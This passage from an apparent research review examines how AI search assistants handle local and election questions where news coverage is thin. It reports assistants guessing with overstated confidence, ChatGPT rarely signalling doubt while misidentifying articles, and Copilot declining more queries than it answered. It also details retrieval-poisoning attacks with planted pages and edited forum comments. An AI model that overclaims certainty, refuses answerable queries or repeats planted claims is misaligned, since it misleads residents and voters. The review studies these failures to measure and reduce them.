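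Another audit, *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), examined how often AI assistants cite AI-written pages. It put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages, with the highest share for environmental questions. The questions were general rather than local. An AI-written page may also be accurate. If a town clerk used a chatbot to summarise the minutes of a meeting, that summary could be the best account of it. But a site that generates its articles from a template or from other AI text adds no reporting.

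Reputable publishers may be worsening the mix of sources available to AI assistants by blocking AI companies' crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite work by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites were more likely to block these crawlers than sites that carry misinformation were. Both kinds of publisher are acting sensibly. A partisan site that exists to spread a message loses nothing if an assistant repeats it, but a newspaper loses visits if an assistant delivers its reporting. Bridgman and Owen found that answers often cover enough of an article to make a visit unnecessary.

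In a large city, an assistant that can't read one newspaper will usually find another. But in a county with one weekly and one partisan site, if the weekly blocks the assistant, the partisan site becomes the only local news outlet it can read. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Companies may use separate crawlers for training and for search, so a paper that blocks only the training crawler can still appear in answers, and some crawlers ignore requests to stay out. Researchers could measure the effect by recording which sources assistants cite about a county before and after its newspaper changes its crawler settings.

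### Voting information in 2026

Researchers have tested election questions more thoroughly than any other local questions. The rules differ by state and often by county, and officials publish the correct answers, so responses are easy to check. Early results were poor. In a 2024 test described in PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, a user asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia. Google's Gemini replied that no voting precinct with that code existed.

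The 2026 studies report error rates from zero to more than a third.

| Source | Time of test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | January–February 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
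| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | To October 2026 | Clear factual error, all election questions | 5.1% |

Much of this spread comes from what each team counted. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 900 English answers to ordinary voters' questions in ten states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation. About 6% were inaccurate. Adding outdated answers brings the total to 12%, and adding answers that left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, brings it to 29%.

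The choice of questions also affects the results. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, pending lawsuits or past controversies, and more than half of their questions for each state were about its own procedures. States United, a group that works on election administration, asked more basic questions about registration, election dates and polling places. Forum AI's figure covers more than voting procedure. It comes from a study of news questions, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the study's subjects as elections and geopolitics. A long answer about a campaign offers more chances for error than a short one about a deadline.

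An average also depends on which assistants a team includes. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the study by Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit Gardner founded. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In the June study, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude's Sonnet 4.6. The two teams asked different questions, but both found that ChatGPT did better than Claude on voting rules. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the October findings.

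The zero in the table is based on at most 323 of the second round's 402 responses. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that in early February, partway through the round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can't misstate a deadline. At least 79 responses had no other text to check. Finding no errors in the rest is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. This is still a large improvement on the 7–8% of a few months earlier, though the first round covered six states and the second only three.

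In the second round, States United found that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 88.9% of its answers. Answers about Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and filing still open, were the worst. ChatGPT's answers about governor's races included an average of more than five Wikipedia links each, and the assistants almost never linked to a state election site when asked who was running. Unlike races for governor, most races for county assessor have no Wikipedia article maintained by volunteers.

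An assistant also has to work out which races a person can vote in. Washington Post reporters had six chatbots write 3,000 voter guides, and Wilkins (2026) describes the results in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to identify a congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did give one, it was wrong 22% of the time. These figures imply that about 41% of guides had the right district, 11% had a wrong one and the rest had none. Wilkins presents the 48% as an error rate, but admitting failure is better than sending a voter to the wrong race. One guide, for a resident of Wyoming, listed candidates in municipal elections as running for federal office. False information in the guides usually came from AI-generated websites.

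In a late October Pew survey that Wilkins cites, only 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information.

### When the sources are at fault

Comparing the models' scores within each state in the June study can help distinguish a shortage of good pages from a weak model. All six models scored between 47% and 70% in Arizona, while scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that every model did badly in Arizona because the state lacked up-to-date pages that were easy to find. In the other two states, they infer, the information was available and some models used it better than others.

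One example is a question about how long Arizona voters have to fix a mail-ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. The permanent law gave them five business days after a federal election, but a temporary law covering 2026 changed this to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline in at least one language. Nobody was trying to mislead voters, but the old rule remained easy to find online, and a voter who followed it could have missed the deadline.

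The same test would be useful for news deserts. If every assistant fails on a county's questions, the likely cause is a lack of pages that answer them. If one assistant succeeds, a page with the answer existed and the others missed it or misread it.

Two of the studies also asked questions in Spanish. This is fairly close to a matched comparison, because the state, the rules and the assistant stay the same while fewer pages are available in the user's language. In the June study, 71% of English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 55% of Spanish answers, mostly because the Spanish answers left out details. In the October study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of those in English got a refusal, an error or no answer. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish.

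De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models cited similar mixes of sources in English and Spanish, so a shortage of pages can't be the whole explanation. Models may write less complete answers in Spanish even from the same material. In the study of same-day news, by contrast, researchers traced lower accuracy in Hindi to retrieval. Comparing counties would remove the effect of language, since every question could be in English.

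### What official pages can replace

Where local journalism is missing, election officials appear to provide much of the information about voting procedure. In the June study, 60% of the citations in answers to the ordinary questions were to government pages, and another 25% were to civic nonprofits. Some answers had no citations, probably because the model hadn't searched, and only a third of these were complete.

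Georgia had the lowest rate of outdated and inaccurate answers of the ten states, at 7%, although many of its residents live in counties with one news outlet or none. One state is weak evidence, and the questions concerned state rules that apply in every county. But the result suggests that residents of news deserts can get good answers about registration as long as the state keeps its website current.

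An answer can omit important information even when good pages are available. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers to a question about this rule mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number and only four explained the check. A resident who knows exactly what to ask gets a better answer, and local reporting is one way people learn what to ask.

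Answers to questions about candidates cite news outlets more heavily. Of the 1.57 million citations in the October study, 17% went to local and regional news outlets and 10.8% to national ones. When the researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, the local and regional share rose to 31%, while the share for reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Partisan outlets supplied 8.3% of the citations on those questions. Assistants evidently use local reporting when it exists, and they use it most when someone has made an accusation. However, the study covered 63 of the country's most competitive races, which attract reporters from well outside the district.

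De la Fuente and colleagues call their results an "encouraging best-case scenario" and warn against applying them to less visible civic matters, about which officials and reporters publish less. A county clerk's website may give the correct date of a school bond vote and the full wording of the question, but it is unlikely to include the fact that the district promised the same roof repairs when voters approved the last bond.

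## Experiments with planted documents

Audits test assistants on the web as it is, where counties with and without a newspaper differ in many other ways, but in an experiment researchers can choose which documents a system finds. Retrieval poisoning means placing documents where a system will retrieve them to change its answers. Most experiments on it come from computer security researchers, who want to know whether an attack can work rather than how often anyone tries it. Some experiments also measure how answers change as the share of honest documents a model reads falls, which is the situation in a news desert.

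### Five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *PoisonedRAG*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding documents and writing an answer from them. They reasoned that the system must retrieve a planted text and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Texts that met only one of these conditions did worse. On one collection, texts that the system always retrieved but that supported no particular answer succeeded for 3% of questions. False passages not adapted for retrieval succeeded for 69%, because the system found only about half of them.

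The researchers used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, they picked 100 factual questions, such as when a certain iPhone came out. They chose a wrong answer to each question and added five texts supporting that answer to the collection. The system retrieved the five texts most similar to the question and passed them to a model. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the model gave the chosen wrong answer, so any other wrong answer counts as a failed attack. With Google's PaLM 2, the rates were 97%, 99% and 91%. Seven other models of that generation, including GPT-4, resisted the attack little better.

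A program scored these answers by looking for the false answer anywhere in the text, so it sometimes counted a failed attack as a success. For example, GPT-4 once replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then named the real composer. When people checked GPT-4's answers on one collection, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

Five planted texts are a tiny share of a collection of millions, but the model was given only five texts per question, and on that same collection 96% of those were planted. It usually had several documents that agreed with one another and none that disagreed. A search assistant would be in a similar position in a county where one owner runs every site that has written about the landfill.

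### The ratio of false to honest documents

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The table gives the attack success rate on each collection.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

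When one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the attack succeeded about half the time, although a model that believed a text picked at random would be fooled only 20% of the time. The likely reason is that many of the honest texts did not answer the question. A system that retrieves by similarity can return texts that are on the right subject but lack the answer, whereas every planted text contains one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further and argues that the PoisonedRAG method works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason to stress PoisonedRAG's limits, but its explanation fits another of Zou and colleagues' results. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, the five planted ones still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

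The relevant ratio is probably between false pages and honest pages that answer the question. A small county may have hundreds of automatically generated pages about its weather and house prices, none of which mentions the landfill. Including them in the ratio would make the county look much safer than it is.

Each planted text in the table replaces an honest one, whereas a newspaper's closure only removes honest ones. The experiment closest to a closure would keep one planted text and reduce the number of honest ones from four to none. Zou and colleagues' results cover only the two ends of that range. The planted text succeeds about half the time alongside four honest texts, and it should succeed nearly always on its own, because they designed each planted text to produce the false answer when it was the only text the model was given.

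Their figures also give a rough idea of what a closure could do. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about a landfill, seven of them credible and three of them lookalikes that repeat the same false claim. At this planted share of 30%, the average of the three collections suggests a success rate of just under 60%. If six of the credible pages disappear, the planted share rises to 75% and the success rate to just under 90%. This is a bad case, because real lookalikes seldom all repeat the same false claim.

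In a later test, failures rose much more gradually as false passages were added. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) used 100 questions about common misconceptions, 74 of which GPT-4o answered correctly without documents. Given three passages from Wikipedia, GPT-4o failed on 28 of those 74. It failed on 31 when one passage was false, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were, so false passages added at most 14 failures. The effect was probably smaller because GPT-4o could already answer these questions from its training data, which no model could do for a question about how a county board voted last night.

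Most of the 28 failures with honest passages were probably hedges. Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average when all three passages were false than when all were honest. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with honest passages must have averaged at most 0.4. The groups are small and the ratings are subjective, but unhelpful passages seem to have made the model vague, while false ones made it state falsehoods outright, which is worse for a resident.

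Security researchers often report planted documents as a share of the whole collection, which is a poor guide to their effect. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that planted ten documents for each of 100 questions in a collection of 5.2 million. The planted documents were 0.019% of the total but dominated what the system retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports a test of search results, not answers, with five planted documents in collections of a few thousand, or 0.10–0.14%. On one collection, a standard score for how well a search ranks relevant documents fell from 0.465 to 0.183. The size of the web therefore gives little protection to a county with few pages on a subject.

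Planting more documents can make an attack less effective. In the *CamoDocs* experiments, raising the number of planted documents from ten to 25 per question made them easier for one filter to catch, and the attack's success rate fell to 19%. A publisher that floods the web with near-identical stories may also make them easier to filter out.

### One false page

Most local disputes would attract one misleading page rather than five. *Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, separates the chance that an assistant finds such a page from the chance that it then repeats its false claim. The researchers gave two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, 641 hard research questions and a search tool. When they inserted a false document directly into the results, the models gave the false answer about 80% of the time. When the larger model had to find the document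 among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the rate was 22.9%. If the model was as likely to give the false answer once it had found the document, it found it for a little under 30% of the questions, so finding the page was the bigger obstacle.

After seeing the false document, the models also searched less and stated higher confidence. They tried to confirm the document, and often gave its answer even when they had found no support. The larger model could answer only 22% of the questions with a clean collection, so it usually had no good answer to set against the false one. Salesforce sells a product that it says protects against such attacks, but the gap between 80% and 22.9% does not especially favour its case.

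Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found that a single false article can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when accurate articles are plentiful. They built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. They then asked six models 587 questions about these worlds, with and without one false article at the top of the first search results. With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could search up to 100 times, and the true facts appeared in several independent articles, but the models rarely looked further when sources disagreed.

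This result is some evidence against the theory that bad sources are dangerous because good ones are scarce. It suggests that a source's position in the results can matter more than the number of sources that contradict it, so a lookalike at the top could mislead an assistant even in a county with a good newspaper. But honest information was harder to use in these worlds than the article count implies. No single honest article contained a complete answer, while the researchers wrote each false article to fit the question's topic. Public records about a county can be scattered in a similar way, with the date in a notice, the vote in the minutes and the cost in a budget. Without a reporter to combine these in one story, an assistant has to piece them together itself.

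Newer models differ in how easily planted documents mislead them. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases, in three kinds of search system, by adding one unreliable website to real search results. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving the unsafe response in 90.5% of cases with the simplest system. Reasoning models generally resisted better, as did systems that made better use of their searches. Of the five risks tested, which included hidden instructions and advertising, misinformation that was hard to verify did the most harm. A claim about a closed-door talk between a commissioner and a landfill operator would be very hard to verify.

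Dong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the bad page had already misled a baseline system, so the 90.5% is not an estimate of how often such a page would mislead an assistant in practice. This selection is useful for comparing models, since a page that misleads no model cannot distinguish them, but it raises every model's failure rate. They also found that content farms and similar sites made up 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked pages in ordinary search results. Turning search on changed one model's yes-or-no position on 46 of 1,000 health questions.

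A page can also mislead a model even if nobody planted it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents led small models to abandon correct answers they had given without any documents. The rate for Llama-8B ranged from 30% to 66% on the same 53 questions, depending on how the prompt presented the document, and was highest when the prompt included instructions. The old Arizona ballot deadline had a similar effect in the audits.

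### Tests on the live web

An attacker on the open web can't be sure of getting documents into a collection or of the system finding them, though laboratory studies generally assume the first and often assume the second. In the live experiment by Guerra and colleagues, no fabricated page surfaced when crawlers had to find a new site unaided. When the researchers submitted new sites to Google by hand, pages from those sites turned up in 14% of Gemini's answers, 30% of Sonar Pro's and 43% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT used them about as often as pages from the six-year-old domain. An old domain evidently helps with some assistants, but a campaign that starts a site a few months before an election can still get its pages into answers.

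False claims attached to a recent event, such as a conference, had the highest odds of success, at 3.6 times the average for the five strategies tested. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy had the lowest, at 0.3 times the average. Guerra and colleagues think conspiratorial wording may make the models more cautious. A false account of last night's board meeting is much closer to the first type, since the meeting happened and a question about it sounds ordinary.

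The experiment provides only weak evidence about the effect of competition from honest pages. Content from a fabricated page about the Jeffrey Epstein case, which reporters have covered heavily, appeared in one of nine answers, but so did content from a page about a far more obscure energy meeting. Pages that gave a familiar idea an unfamiliar name, so that honest material existed under the usual name, had lower odds of appearing in answers than pages about invented terms. This difference fits the theory but could be due to chance. Some topics were also much easier to exploit than others for reasons the researchers could not identify, so a convincing test would have to keep the topic the same and change only the amount of honest coverage.

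An attacker may not need their own website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run many searches and write a long report. For many subjects, these agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and other pages that the public can edit. The researchers altered copies of search results, not the real pages. In one test, they added a dozen words to the preview of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. When asked for the best Mexican restaurants near the city, an agent then recommended one that does not exist.

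Across several topics, agents mentioned the promoted item in 38–51% of reports when a search returned one altered preview. When the researchers instead added the text to a full thread, where it made up at most 4% of the words, the rate was 30–53%. One comment could affect a group of related questions, whereas the PoisonedRAG texts seldom surfaced for questions they were not written for (0.3% of them in one test). In a news desert where people discuss the county mainly on a public forum, a single comment could have an unusually wide reach.

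### Writing for AI search engines

Writing true pages so that an assistant will choose them is ordinary marketing, unlike planting false ones, which is an attack. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, which means changing a page to make it more visible in AI-written answers. Publishers have a strong reason to try it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked one of its sources, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary. A publisher that loses most of its visits can still try to get its content or point of view into the summary.

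Researchers disagree about how well the technique works. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain which sources they preferred, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to follow them. The rewritten pages became more visible in their tests. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most such methods were useless or harmful, while conventional search optimisation still worked.

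Part of the disagreement may come from where the tests begin. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies of this kind usually start with a fixed set of top search results. Such studies therefore measure how a page competes with others the system has already found. Guerra and colleagues tested optimisation on the live web, where a page first has to be found. They gave 46 of their 56 pages, but not the other ten, features linked to retrieval or citation, such as statistics and an early summary. The features made no detectable difference. The experiment was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

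These findings are consistent if style matters mainly when pages compete. In a city where five outlets cover the school budget, a better-written summary might determine which one an assistant cites. In a county with one page on the subject, the assistant will use that page or nothing, so the publisher gains more from getting into the search index, which conventional optimisation helps with, than from polishing the text. Pink-slime networks have been producing indexed pages full of town names and figures for years, so many of them may need no new technique to get cited.

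It is also hard to say where optimisation becomes manipulation. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models are most easily influenced by text that closely matches the user's question, whether or not the text is true. Matching the words people search for is also standard advice for honest publishers. To penalise only manipulators, a search company would have to check whether each page was true.

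Even a fact-check would miss much of what campaigns do, because an article can mislead by omission. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which presents another optimisation method, acknowledges that people could misuse it by fabricating citations or adding unsupported claims. Its rewriting instructions therefore forbid invented quotations, sources and figures. A landfill operator could follow all of those rules and still publish an article about thirty new jobs that doesn't mention the wells.

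### From laboratory collections to a county's web pages

Several features of the experiments make planted documents look more dangerous than they would be online. Zou and colleagues' system ranked texts only by similarity to the question, with no spam filter and no distinction between known and unknown sources. The model was also instructed to answer from the retrieved texts, and the *Stale-Document Poisoning* results suggest that this instruction can itself increase errors. The models in the best dose experiment date from 2023, so the 2024 percentages can't be assumed to apply to current assistants, although Shah and Ozgur's results for GPT-5 show that newer models can still fail badly.

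Spam filters may offer less protection against well-written pages. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language research judged 600 documents, a quarter of them honest. They flagged as suspicious 57% of the PoisonedRAG texts, 15% of the texts from a newer method designed to read naturally, and 7% of the honest documents. A pink-slime article about a school board can also read naturally, since much of its content is ordinary news.

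The experiments also understate, for other reasons, how easily models could be misled on local questions. Many used facts that the models had probably learned in training, and a model that learned nothing about a subject has less to check a document against. Guerra and colleagues used one page per topic and regard their results as a lower bound, since several sites could appear to confirm one another. The Metric Media network has more than a thousand sites.

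The largest gap is that nearly all the planted documents assert something plainly false, and attack success rate measures how often that falsehood appears in the answer. An answer that correctly reports the landfill postponement but leaves out the wells would therefore count as a failed attack. Zhang and colleagues come closer because they count how often a report promotes something, but the things they promoted were also invented.

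A better test for local news would plant only true articles that leave out inconvenient facts. Researchers could ask an assistant open questions about a real board meeting, such as "What happened with the landfill?", and count how many of the main facts in the complete record appear in its answers. They could then remove the independent reports one at a time and see which facts disappear from the answers first.

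## Experiments with missing or inadequate documents: declining to answer and calibration

In a news desert, ordinary gaps in coverage are probably a more common problem than planted pages. A search about last night's landfill vote may return the meeting agenda, a state web page on landfill permits and a story about another county's board. All three can be accurate without containing the result. The assistant has to detect that the answer is missing. It can decline to answer or report the part it found, but it may guess instead.

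### Sufficient context

A wrong answer can mean that the model misread good documents or that the documents never contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, offers a way to tell these cases apart. A question has sufficient context if the retrieved text supports a plausible answer to it. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient, however relevant it may be. Applied to the question "What did the board decide about the landfill?", the definition gives these labels:

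| Text that the search returns | Label |
|---|---|
| Minutes recording a 4–3 vote to postpone | Sufficient |
| The agenda, which lists the landfill vote | Insufficient |
| One report of a postponement and one of an approval | Insufficient |
| A single false report that the board approved the expansion | Sufficient |

The last row follows because the definition of sufficient context does not require the answer to be true. Joren and colleagues wanted a label that a system could assign before anyone knows the right answer. A check for sufficient context could therefore detect that a report is missing, but not that the only report available is a false one from a lookalike site.

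Shared place names can also make text insufficient. In one of the paper's examples, a page that places someone in "Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, unless something else on the page rules out Paris, Texas. Many states have a Union County, so a page about "the Union County board" may not be enough to identify the state.

Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label questions from three benchmarks. On FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages, about 77% of questions had sufficient context. On Musique, where each answer requires combining several facts, only 45% did.

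*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports the best-known result, that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first appears to cover a whole benchmark, while the second covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short, and those may be harder. The prompt that accompanied the documents also told models to finish with "The answer is:" and did not mention declining to answer.

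Gemma did better on the 52 questions that people labelled as having insufficient context, but it still answered about a third of them wrongly.

| Model (all from 2024) | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Joren and colleagues also found that models were less likely to decline when given documents. The share of questions declined fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of this drop may be desirable, although they present it as a paradox. The figures seem to come from FreshQA, where an ideal model would decline the 23% or so of questions that lack sufficient context. By that standard, Gemini with documents declined about the right number of questions, though not necessarily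 the right ones, and Claude still declined too many.

On the three benchmarks, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which they had insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models had mostly learned these answers in training. The result of last night's vote can't be in the training data, so guesses about local government should be right less often. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because an assistant that guesses whether the board approved the expansion will be right about half the time. An audit made up of such questions could make the assistant look fairly competent.

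### Why models answer anyway

Search helps models answer questions that have answers, but it can make them slightly worse at recognising questions that don't. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary detail. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while average abstention on the unanswerable half fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Without it, average abstention fell by 2.5 points.

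Models did worst on questions that omitted a detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the state or the country. They abstained on only 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it. A resident who asks about "the county board" without naming the county leaves out a similar detail.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered more than whether the model searched. Xie and colleagues used a model to classify the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Six models abstained on 16–20% of questions when they found only documents that appeared to support an answer, and on 89–99% when they found only documents indicating that there wasn't one. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added artificial documents indicating that there was no answer, abstention rose by only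 3.6 points, perhaps because those documents ranked poorly.

Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that no answer was available, since people seldom publish pages about what they don't know. Local reporters are an exception, writing for example that the board has not set a new date for the vote or that the county has yet to release its well test results. When a newspaper closes, an assistant may lose the pages that would have shown that a question was still open.

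Nearly useful search results may do more harm than plainly useless ones. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, the models' cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times what it had been, largely because they searched more, but they abstained just as often. On the live web, they abstained a little less. *CLADE* (2026) reports that accurate but overly general passages can lead models to guess instead of abstaining. A county newsletter that says the board "took action on several waste matters" might lead a model to guess at the landfill question. The paper also cites Setiawan's finding that telling small models to abstain works when the evidence is missing but fails when it is misleading.

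*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 open models that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such questions. Some of the models were tiny by current standards, so the upper end of that range is weak evidence about commercial assistants. The paper also tested ways to detect missing evidence on a benchmark of invented news stories, where models can't rely on memory. Four methods that relied on reading the model's answer did barely better than chance.

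Training models to reason appears to make them worse at noticing when information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that such training made models more accurate but worse at abstaining, and that larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models tuned only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. Making a given model reason for longer seems to matter less. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its abstention rate from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

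More searching doesn't necessarily help. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the pages that supported the correct answers from the search results. Every model tested then did worse with search than without it, which suggests that the models gave up correct answers they already had in favour of whatever the search returned.

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini declined to answer less often after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation. A resident who has just received good answers about the weather and the library's opening hours may therefore be more likely to get a guess when asking about the board.

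### Measuring calibration

An assistant that does answer can still say how sure it is. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

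Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about a county, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. Since all ten answers have the same stated confidence, they fall in one group, and the calibration error is |0.6 − 0.9|, or 0.30. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so the result casts doubt on the stated confidence. But ten answers are too few to establish the assistant's true accuracy, which could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

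A low calibration error does not make an assistant useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system can be well calibrated while stating nearly the same confidence every time. If the assistant gave 60% confidence for all ten answers and six were right, its calibration error would be zero, but a resident still couldn't tell which answers to check. One measure that helps is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the same ten answers.

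| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four right) and 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 |

The third assistant is the most useful, because its lower confidence warns the resident about the group that contains three of the four errors.

### Confidence after a search

Searching can raise a model's confidence in answers that are still wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first answered from memory, the second could search, and the third had extra training in using search. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.3% and then to 43.1%. On the questions that all three versions got wrong, average confidence also rose, from 88% to 90% and then to 95%. A tool for running code had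 the opposite effect on mathematics problems, possibly because code that fails gives the model a clear sign of error, while an irrelevant web page does not.

*NOVA* (2026) tested two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, by giving them a passage containing the correct answer. Adding irrelevant passages raised their stated confidence and worsened their calibration. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one left their confidence about the same but made their answers much less reliable. If two accounts of a county meeting conflicted, models like these would sound as sure as if there were only one.

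Larger models have shown similar problems. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced flaws, such as a missing fact or a contradiction. When asked how confident they were, the models gave the maximum level more than 73% of the time but were right in only 40–69% of cases. The best-calibrated model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a calibration error of 0.286, about as large as in the ten-answer example.

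Search does not always worsen calibration. *TimeSeek* (2026), a forecasting study, found that search consistently helped with questions about economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology. It also cites Lacombe and colleagues, who found that search improved calibration on general questions. The effect may depend on how much good material is available. If so, calibration should be worse on questions about news deserts, but these experiments do not compare places.

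According to *DualStake* (2026), agents that search repeatedly and write up their findings are usually overconfident unless developers train them specifically in calibration.

### Refusals by assistants in use

The Tow Center tested eight search tools in February 2025, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

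Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so declining to answer would often have been the right response. ChatGPT never declined, and it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, although it misidentified 134 articles. Copilot was the exception. It declined more queries than it answered, even though none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler.

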